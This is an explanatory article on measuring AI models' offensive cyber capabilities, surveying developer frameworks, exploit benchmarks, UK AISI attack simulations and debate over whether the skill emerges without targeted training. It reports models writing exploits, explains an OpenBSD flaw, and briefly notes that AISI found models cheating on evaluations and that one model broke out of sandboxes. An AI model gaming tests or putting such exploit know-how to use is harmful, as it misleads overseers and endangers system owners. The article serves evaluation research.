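# Whether AI developers should measure offensive cyber capabilities they do not intend to improve

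## What it means to measure a capability without trying to improve it

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems without the owner's permission. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now have a good deal of this ability, and several AI developers test for it before they release a new model. Some of them say they do not train for it. People in AI governance still debate whether testing for the capability without training for it makes sense as a policy.

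The release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is a clear example. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, says the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a technical document on the model's abilities and risks, reports results from five tests of offensive cyber capability and from simulated network attacks that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran with the model.

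Anthropic chose not to build offensive cyber skills into its model but put effort into measuring them, and found that the model had far more skill than its predecessor. It attributed the gain to general improvement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a UK AISI view that fits this explanation, which is that attack skills increasingly come as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. If these skills develop whether or not anyone trains for them, it is unclear what a company achieves by not training for them, or why a company that holds back should measure them.

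### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired. An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. If a manufacturer ships every garage door with the same radio code, the shared code is the vulnerability, and using another customer's remote to open the door and steal what is inside is the exploit. Turning a software flaw into an exploit can be hard, since many flaws only crash a program and it takes skill to get from a crash to control. Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them.

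A dual-use skill can serve both attack and defence. Someone who finds a fault in a brand of garage door can warn the manufacturer or rob the houses that have it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or the tester may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. Elicitation is the effort (prompts, tools, computing budget, sometimes extra training) that testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. On one benchmark, for example, Anthropic ran Opus 5 both without interruption and with an automatic prompt to keep trying whenever the model gave up early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks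 in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, lists fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, among the methods testers use to find a model's upper limit. A tester who fine-tunes a copy of a model to measure its capability also improves that copy, so measuring and improving are not entirely separate.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules that stop users from drawing on a capability without removing it from the model. With Opus 5, a first filter monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic set these filters to allow searches for flaws in source code but block searches for flaws in compiled programs, a method it associates more with malicious users. The filters also block exploit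 writing and penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's systems at the client's request. Anthropic turned its safeguards off for the capability tests because otherwise the tests would mostly have measured the filters.

### Four separate decisions

A developer decides whether to train for the capability, whether to test for it, whether to publish the results, and whether to release the model. People who argue about restraint often treat these as one decision, but a developer can do some and not others.

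Here, abstention means only that a developer chooses not to do targeted training, which is training intended to raise a model's performance on cyber tasks. Anthropic abstained with Opus 5 and answered yes to the other three questions.

A developer can publish a model's test results without releasing the model. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that Anthropic did this with a research model. In laboratory tests, the model found flaws and combined them into working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Anthropic had reported the flaws to the manufacturers before publishing. As far as Root.cz could establish, nobody outside the company had repeated the tests, and few people could because the model was unreleased.

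Release is hardly a yes-or-no decision any more, because a developer can offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names in June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards that hand certain requests to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It kept this arrangement in November and let organisations apply for the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers could by then use Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product without going through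 the verification programme for cyber work.

Most objections apply to only one of the four decisions, so it helps to keep them separate. The fear that public scores will set off a race is an objection to publishing, and a developer could meet it by showing the results privately to a government institute. Someone who worries that criminals will use a model to attack a hospital is objecting to its release with few restrictions. Neither objection is a reason for the developer to avoid finding out what its model can do. The decisions are not fully independent, however, because without test results a developer has little basis for choosing its safeguards or deciding who should have access.

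### What a safety framework commits a developer to

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling severe risks from its models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer names the risks, sets capability thresholds for them, tests whether its models have reached those thresholds, and adds protections when they have. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger protections are due. Fixing it in advance is useful because the company decides what would worry it before it has a finished product waiting to ship.

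Every member of the Forum has a framework that treats cyber attacks as a key risk. A model generally crosses a threshold if it enables someone with little expertise to carry out a sophisticated attack, or if it carries out a whole attack without human help, but the wording varies widely. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind's threshold was enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Meta described outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice. OpenAI had two levels, "High" for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks and "Critical" for one that can, for example, produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

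These formulas leave a lot to judgement. The Forum concedes that the industry has not agreed on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, and that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Between August and November 2025, the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, rose from 27% to 76%. OpenAI responded in December by planning to prepare for and evaluate each new model as though it could reach High.

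Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. In the Opus 5 system card, however, the assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. The cyber results are in a separate chapter, where Anthropic set the level of safeguards by comparing Opus 5 with other models. Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some respects approached Mythos 5, so ordinary users would get safeguards similar to Fable 5's.

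xAI, the maker of the Grok models, relied on comparison more heavily. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the company reported a 53% success rate on CyBench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, measured before safeguards. It concluded that because the model did not exceed the current frontier, it did not substantially increase the risk. There is something to this, since an attacker gains little from a second-best tool. But the argument works only if attackers can already get the best one, and xAI did not name the models it had in mind. On the date of xAI's card, April 7, 2026, Anthropic also published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it was giving only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, according to *Section 1*, an outside summary of that card. If the frontier includes models like that one, staying behind it is no great reassurance.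 A standard that rises with the best model also has no point at which a developer must stop and add protections, and supplying such a point is the job of a fixed threshold.

None of the cyber thresholds the Forum lists depends on how a model acquired its ability. A developer that trained hard for cyber skill and one that never thought about it must apply the same protections if their models reach the same level. Choosing not to improve cyber capabilities is a separate decision, which those thresholds neither require nor reward.

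### Where developers stand

A developer can train a model to improve the capability for defenders' benefit, train it to reduce the capability, or do neither. OpenAI chose the first option in December 2025, when it wrote that it was investing in strengthening its models for defensive tasks such as auditing code and repairing vulnerabilities. The company conceded that defense and offense share techniques, so this work very likely affects offensive skill too. To address that risk, OpenAI relied on safeguards and tiered access for defenders.

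Anthropic describes its decision not to improve Opus 5's cyber capabilities in two slightly different ways. In the launch post, it says it "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks, which suggests that it kept such tasks out of the training data. In the system card, it says it "did not deliberately train" the model on them, which suggests only that it didn't add them on purpose. The difference could matter because ordinary programming data contains plenty of material about security flaws. Outsiders have only the company's word for either description, because UK AISI's trials measured what Opus 5 could do and cannot show what went into its training.

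Anthropic also takes this stance on particular models, not across the whole company. It described another model, Sonnet 5, as not optimised for cyber capabilities, but it offers Mythos 5.2 to approved customers as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

Active reduction means changing the training process or the finished model so that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. One method is unlearning, in which engineers try to remove a specific ability after training. The Frontier Model Forum includes unlearning in a list of possible protections, which it offers as an overview, not a recommendation.

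It is harder to tell whether other developers try to improve the capability. xAI disclosed that it trained Grok 4.20 to improve "specific knowledge and capabilities" but did not say whether these included cyber skill. Google DeepMind and Meta have set thresholds that commit them to watching for the capability, but the thresholds do not show whether either company trains for it. The Forum's list of thresholds covers six firms, none of them Chinese.

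| Stance on training | Tests for the capability | Does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue it for defenders | OpenAI, December 2025: strengthens models for defensive tasks and evaluates each as if it could reach "High" | – |
| Leave it alone | Anthropic, July 2026: no deliberate cyber training of Opus 5, five capability tests | – |
| Actively reduce it | – (the Frontier Model Forum describes the technique) | – |
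| Not stated in the document | xAI, April 2026: tests Grok 4.20 on CyBench before safeguards | – |

The empty right-hand column is weak evidence that every developer tests, because a developer that runs no cyber tests has no results to publish and little reason to say so. Some of the empty cells would still be hard to defend. A developer that tried to remove the capability without testing could not know whether the removal had worked, and one that trained for it without testing would be strengthening a capability it had chosen not to examine. The serious alternative to Anthropic's position is to leave the capability alone and not measure it either, on the grounds that a company that does not want a skill should not build tools to track it.

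Not measuring these capabilities is attractive only if measurement does little good or some harm, and people disagree about both. Test results may give developers and defenders a warning they can act on, or they may be too uncertain to guide anyone. Testing may also influence development, because a team that tracks a score for every new model may start making training decisions with it in mind, even if nobody set out to raise it.

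People also disagree about how much it helps to keep cyber tasks out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, thought it could give defenders some time but "won't work for long". By September 2026, Opus 5.5, a newer model in the same line, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). If developers in other countries reach similar levels and publish models that anyone can download and modify, one company's restraint may have very little effect on what attackers can obtain.

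## How offensive capability is tested

In most tests of offensive cyber capability, a tester gives the model some software or a network, sets a goal and a budget, lets the model work without human help, and checks whether it reached the goal. Small choices at each step can change the score a great deal.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in V8 into working exploits. V8 is the engine that runs websites' code inside Chrome, Edge and many other programs. It is a hard target. It runs on billions of devices behind several layers of defences, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, though it has already fixed them.

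The model works in an isolated environment that contains the source code of the vulnerable version, copies of the program to experiment on, and the usual tools for writing and debugging code. It also gets the patch that fixed the flaw and a short description of the flaw, but no example of an attack. Since the patch shows where the flaw is, the model doesn't have to find it. In the garage door example, this is like having the manufacturer's recall notice and trying to open a door whose owner ignored it. Real attackers also work from patches when people are slow to install updates.

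Lee and Brumley divided the path from a flaw to full control into 16 capabilities and grouped these into five tiers, with tier 1 the most serious. V8's sandbox is partway along this path. It is a barrier around the memory that a web page's code uses, and it keeps a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker deeper access to the browser. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, and eight public models.

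| Tier | What the model must do | Flaws on which Mythos Preview did it (of 41) | Highest count among the public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Make the program run the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | Gain some control over memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 16 |
| 2 | Get past the sandbox to the program's other memory | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | Take control of the program | 18 | 1 |

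Mythos Preview used each of the 18 flaws in the last row to run code of its own choosing. In a browser, running such code is like taking over an entire tab. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the public model in that row, gained control of what the program did next but did not run its own code.

Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. On that measure, GPT-5.5 doesn't look far behind Mythos Preview, with 27 flaws to 37. Most of the difference between them is in what they achieved beyond the sandbox, where a flaw becomes much more useful to an attacker. A test that stopped at crashes would have missed that difference.

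Software does all the marking. At tier 4, it runs the model's attack on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of V8, and a crash in the vulnerable version alone is good evidence that the model triggered the right flaw. At the higher tiers, the software typically sets a random challenge, such as reading a secret number from a part of memory that should be out of reach. It repeats the challenge three times with new values and gives credit only if the attack works every time. In 429 submissions, the models used a fixed memory address that was no longer correct in the next round, so none of these earned credit.

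The budget is 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley avoided a limit in dollars or hours because models differ so much in price and speed. An average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and less than a dollar with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Each model made three attempts at every flaw and its best result counted, so Mythos Preview's score of 18 means that it succeeded at least once on 18 flaws. On a typical one of these flaws, it succeeded in two of the three attempts.

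ExploitBench ends when the attacker's code runs. A criminal would still have to make that code do something useful, hide it from security software, and get it to work on a machine whose exact version is uncertain. Lee and Brumley warn against treating a score as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

### Other tests of exploit writing

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its models on it. The model gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must break into a running copy of the program to retrieve a secret string. The standard version has a two-hour limit and switches off some of the software's defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, an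 Anthropic model from February 2026.

These totals count only the attempts in which the model used the intended flaw, as judged by another AI model. With other routes included, Mythos Preview retrieved the string 226 times and Opus 4.6 did so 36 times. The lower figures better measure whether a model can exploit the flaw it was given, but a real attacker would use any flaw that worked. Relying on an AI judge can also introduce errors that ExploitBench avoids.

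Scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are not directly comparable because the tests use different flaws, limits and tools. Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench and 17% of those in ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench leaves V8's defences switched on. This gap is weak evidence of which test is harder. Comparing two models on the same test is much more reliable.

Anthropic also uses two tests of its own. In the first, the model looks for flaws in projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds open-source software large amounts of unusual input to find crashes. The model's score depends on how serious a fault it can cause, from a simple crash to full control. The second test gives the model known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 browser and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them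 could therefore do reasonably well on the first test and badly on the second.

SCONE-bench tests whether a model can steal funds from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The model must find and exploit a flaw in each contract in a simulation, and its score is the value of the funds it takes. To keep models from relying on memorized exploits, Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose exploits became public only after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

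A dollar total is easy to understand, but with only 12 contracts it depends heavily on a few large ones. The gap arose mostly because Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the best score among Anthropic's recent models has doubled every 0.7 months, but a trend based on so few contracts deserves some caution.

### Attacks on whole networks

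An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. An intruder may also have to explore a network, steal passwords and move from one computer to another. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test these skills one at a time. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute described such challenges as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

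UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which a model attempts a whole attack. In its earlier ranges, AISI's experts arranged weaknesses in a chain so that each successful step led to the next. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, that version of the model finished three runs in ten and a later version finished six.

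The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in three out of ten runs. AISI found that the first version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment. A low score on a range can therefore be hard to interpret, as this failure provided very little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

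Zero Energy is much harder. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the model to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a computer with network access but no login details, and its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

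AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the simulation in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra, which lost one further run to an infrastructure fault, in 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security adds that the models planned experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

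The test was easier than its designers intended. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, though they still started without credentials. The designers had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, in The Straits Times, reports that UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' capability, because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved their performance. But they might do worse against a real company, where they might start from a worse position and someone might be watching.

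### Time horizons

Scores from different tests are hard to combine into one measure of progress. A cyber time horizon is an attempt to solve this by measuring each task by the time a human expert would need. Testers estimate that time for each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour would succeed on about 80% of tasks that take an expert an hour.

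In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Time horizons can show a trend across several years of models, but the trend applies only to the kinds of task in the test, and AISI describes its own set as narrow. A model with a time horizon of several hours cannot necessarily do everything a security expert can do in that time.

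### How the tester affects the score

UK AISI's estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was close to solving it, so a low limit can make a model look far less capable than it is. When Lyptus Research, which also measures cyber time horizons, allowed a model more tokens, the model's measured horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

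The best token limit is hard to choose in advance. UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its earlier ranges. Mythos Preview was still making more progress with each increase up to that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI has also found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so even a trend line depends partly on the limit the tester chose.

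A time limit can favour faster models. Lee and Brumley point out that some models completed about eight times as many turns as others within ExploitGym's two hours. A slower model may have had far fewer chances to correct its mistakes, regardless of its skill.

A model's results also depend on the tools and prompts it is given. In a second version of ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley added automatic messages that told the model to keep going, submit what it had or wrap up. With this coaching, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13. When they replaced their standard tools with Codex, OpenAI's coding program, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 20 flaws and ran its own code on one, at about a fifth of the cost per run.

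The same coaching cut the tier 3 score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 flaws to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with coaching and 18 without, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across the two set-ups. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should therefore try several set-ups, because one that helps one model may hurt another.

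Safeguards can also lower a score, so Anthropic turned them off when it tested Opus 5, and UK AISI did the same for Zero Energy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's published results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the access it gives to approved defenders. Such scores overstate what an ordinary user could get from the public version, unless that user finds a way around the safeguards.

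These problems mostly make a model look weaker than it is, but other errors make it look stronger. AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers need to read the records of successful runs as well as count them.

### Saturation and the move to real systems

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. ExploitBench reached this point quickly. In May 2026 the best model exploited fewer than half of the software flaws it was tested on, and on September 1 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

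Some of the improvement could have come from memory. The flaws in ExploitBench are public and people have written about how to exploit them, so a model may have seen those accounts during training. Lee and Brumley's random challenges block answers that rely on a copied memory address, but a model can still remember a general method. OpenAI had the same concern and built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on it.

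The 61-point drop may reflect less help from memory or newer flaws that are harder to exploit, and one pair of scores can't separate the two explanations. During this test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. Memory would be unlikely to explain those attacks, so a test built from repaired flaws had also produced working attacks on unrepaired ones.

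Zero Energy lasted no longer than ExploitBench. UK AISI spent five months on it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A model solved it the first time the institute used the test. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median.

Testers have responded by turning to real systems, where the supply of hard problems is much larger. In FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

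| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Scores on FrontierCyber clearly still have room to rise. By contrast, Astra solved 20 of the 22 smaller, self-contained tasks in Irregular's set at least once. The test writers' difficulty labels may not reflect what is hard for a model, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

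Results from tests on real systems are harder to interpret and compare. Nobody knows in advance how many flaws a real product contains, so when a model fails, it may have missed something or there may have been little to find. Once the manufacturer repairs a flaw, later models face a different product, which makes it harder to compare them with earlier ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was difficult enough for the model, so the company had it search for unknown flaws instead. Cheng and colleagues consider such demonstrations useful but would prefer tests that give precise scores.

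### Defenders and real-world harm

None of these tests includes a human security team that notices the attack and responds. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, which the earlier ranges lacked, but nobody was there to investigate an alarm or disconnect a machine. This could matter a lot over a 15-hour run. An attacker whose activity looks suspicious can still finish a simulation, but a company with security staff working overnight might stop the attack in the first hour. UK AISI's results can't show how often that would happen.

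Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the agency commonly sees. His judgement rests on how poorly many real networks are defended, which a score from a hardened simulation cannot show.

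Inferring real-world harm from a score is harder still, because harm depends on who wants to attack, whether they can get the model without its safeguards, and what they could already do without the model. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Trials with human participants address that question more directly by comparing how far people get with and without a model. RAND, a US research organisation, ran such a trial with 157 people. Even a clear result would apply only to the participants and tasks tested. An experienced criminal group might gain much less from the same model than a beginner would, or might use it to attack many more targets at once.

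## Whether the capability grows when nobody trains for it

Test scores can show that a model's offensive cyber capability has risen, but not why. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cyber skills. They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

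If targeted training produces most of the gain in offensive cyber capability, a developer that leaves it out could keep the capability well below what is possible. Leaving it out would do much less to limit the capability if most of the gain comes from general improvements to the model.

Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a register, a small store inside the processor, which is a step short of a full exploit. The researchers ran the OSS-Fuzz test on about 7,000 entry points and graded the results on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully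 patched targets.

### Why programming skill carries over to attack

Carlini and colleagues argue that whatever makes a model better at patching vulnerabilities also makes it better at exploiting them. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security.

Computers on the internet number the data they send, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a report comes in, it checks the end of the reported range but not the start, and the missing check is usually harmless. The code also mishandles a report that both closes the only gap on the list and opens a new one. It tries to attach the new gap to the entry it has just deleted, and the machine crashes.

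That shouldn't be possible, because the start of the range would have to be both below the gap and above everything the receiver had already reported. But OpenBSD compares these numbers by subtracting them in 32-bit arithmetic, and the sign of the result flips when they are about 2³¹ apart. OpenBSD doesn't check the start of the range, so an attacker can send a number that far away. OpenBSD then treats the number as meeting both conditions and crashes.

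Repairing this flaw and exploiting it both require working out how a missing check, a badly handled list and an arithmetic overflow combine. After that, an attacker only needs to send the packet.

Mythos Preview basically finds flaws of this kind by debugging. The researchers gave it a program and its source code and, in a short prompt, essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging output if needed, and writes a report with steps to reproduce the fault. Software engineers do this every day, so training a model to fix ordinary bugs will probably strengthen most of these skills.

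The overlap is weaker when the attacker wants control of a machine and not just a crash. The attacker then has to arrange the program's memory precisely, get past defences designed to prevent that, and often combine several flaws, none of which is necessary to fix the bug. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it. General training in programming is therefore likely to improve a model's ability to find flaws more than its ability to exploit them.

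### Doubts about the explanation

Beren Millidge, who works on training language models and writes as beren, suspects that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on cyberattacks. He calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

His argument is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, software checks each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This works well when tasks are plentiful and success is easy to check. Cyberattacks meet both conditions, since there is a huge amount of open-source software to practise on and confirming a break-in is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic also already had isolated environments in which its models practised programming, so adding attacks would have been a natural next step.

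Millidge also thinks the pattern of results suggests that Mythos Preview's developer targeted cyber skill. In his view, making a model larger brings modest gains in all areas, while a sharp rise in one skill usually means that the developer targeted it. Mythos Preview improved enormously in cyber skill, substantially in software engineering, and less in most other areas.

Millidge wrote that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had not said explicitly where the skills came from. Carlini and colleagues had done so on the day of the announcement. His essay therefore doesn't rebut their statement or give evidence that it was false, but his general point about sharp rises still needs an answer.

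Both accounts could be partly true. Training on ordinary programming tasks may well include fixing memory errors, and many memory errors are vulnerabilities. A model could get a lot of relevant practice this way without anyone at Anthropic choosing to teach it to attack.

To measure how sharp the rise was, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared recent models with the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend, but the intervals are wide enough that its lead may not have been much larger than GPT-5.5's.

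Epoch AI also found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the gain therefore came between those versions, which fits Millidge's emphasis on the later stages of training. However, general training in programming can also happen late.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploit writing, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. After the model's release, twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview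 found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

If Anthropic had trained for exploit writing, we would expect a jump concentrated there, because exploit writing overlaps less with ordinary programming. But a moderate gain in general reliability could also produce such a jump, because an exploit is a chain of steps and a model gets full credit only if it completes all of them. For example, if an exploit had ten independent steps and the model completed each with probability p, it would finish the exploit with probability p¹⁰, which is about 11% when p is 0.80 and about 60% when p is 0.95. Real exploits aren't ten equal and independent steps, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

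Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 system card, that Mythos Preview was also above trend on Anthropic's index of overall capability, which he attributes to the model's size. This general improvement makes a sharp rise in cyber skill less surprising and weaker evidence of targeted training, though it doesn't rule such training out.

### The models that followed

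Anthropic's later models are more useful evidence, because the company said it had not trained several of them for cyber skill. It released one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, the week after announcing Mythos Preview. The launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says Anthropic also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities during training, which means trying to lower them without lowering the model's other skills. The post does not explain how Anthropic did this or how well it worked.

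The results were modest. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73% on CyberGym, in which a model reproduces known flaws from a description, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 74%. Both scored 96% on Cybench, which was by then too easy to be informative. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 built full exploits in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6, and its rate of partial success rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. The size of that rise is uncertain, because Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.8 lists Opus 4.7's rate of partial success or better in the Firefox test as only 35.2%.

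Opus 4.7 was notably better at programming than Opus 4.6, so its flat CyberGym score may mean that the efforts to reduce its cyber capabilities had some effect. Higher scores were possible, as Mythos 5 later scored 83.8%. But Anthropic did not publish results for a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction, and a flat score could have other causes. At best, the efforts roughly cancelled out the gains the model would otherwise have made, without taking it clearly below Opus 4.6.

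The capability rose again with Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, compared with Opus 4.7, the rate of full Firefox exploits went from 1.2% to 8.8%, the CyberGym score from 73.1% to 78.8%, and the ExploitBench average from 3.66 to 5.45 capabilities out of 16. The two models were about equal on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.7 produced the more serious faults on a few targets. Anthropic says it avoided cyber training with Opus 4.8, but it did not say in the card's cyber chapter whether it repeated its efforts to reduce the capability. If it dropped those efforts, part of the rise could be a return to the level Opus 4.7 would have reached without them.

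Sonnet 5, from a less capable line of Anthropic models, shows that cyber skills don't always rise together. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, it did better on three tests and considerably worse on the fourth:

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model caused at least a crash | 31.6% | 54.5% |
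| ExploitBench: average capabilities out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with partial success | 8.8% | 13.2% |
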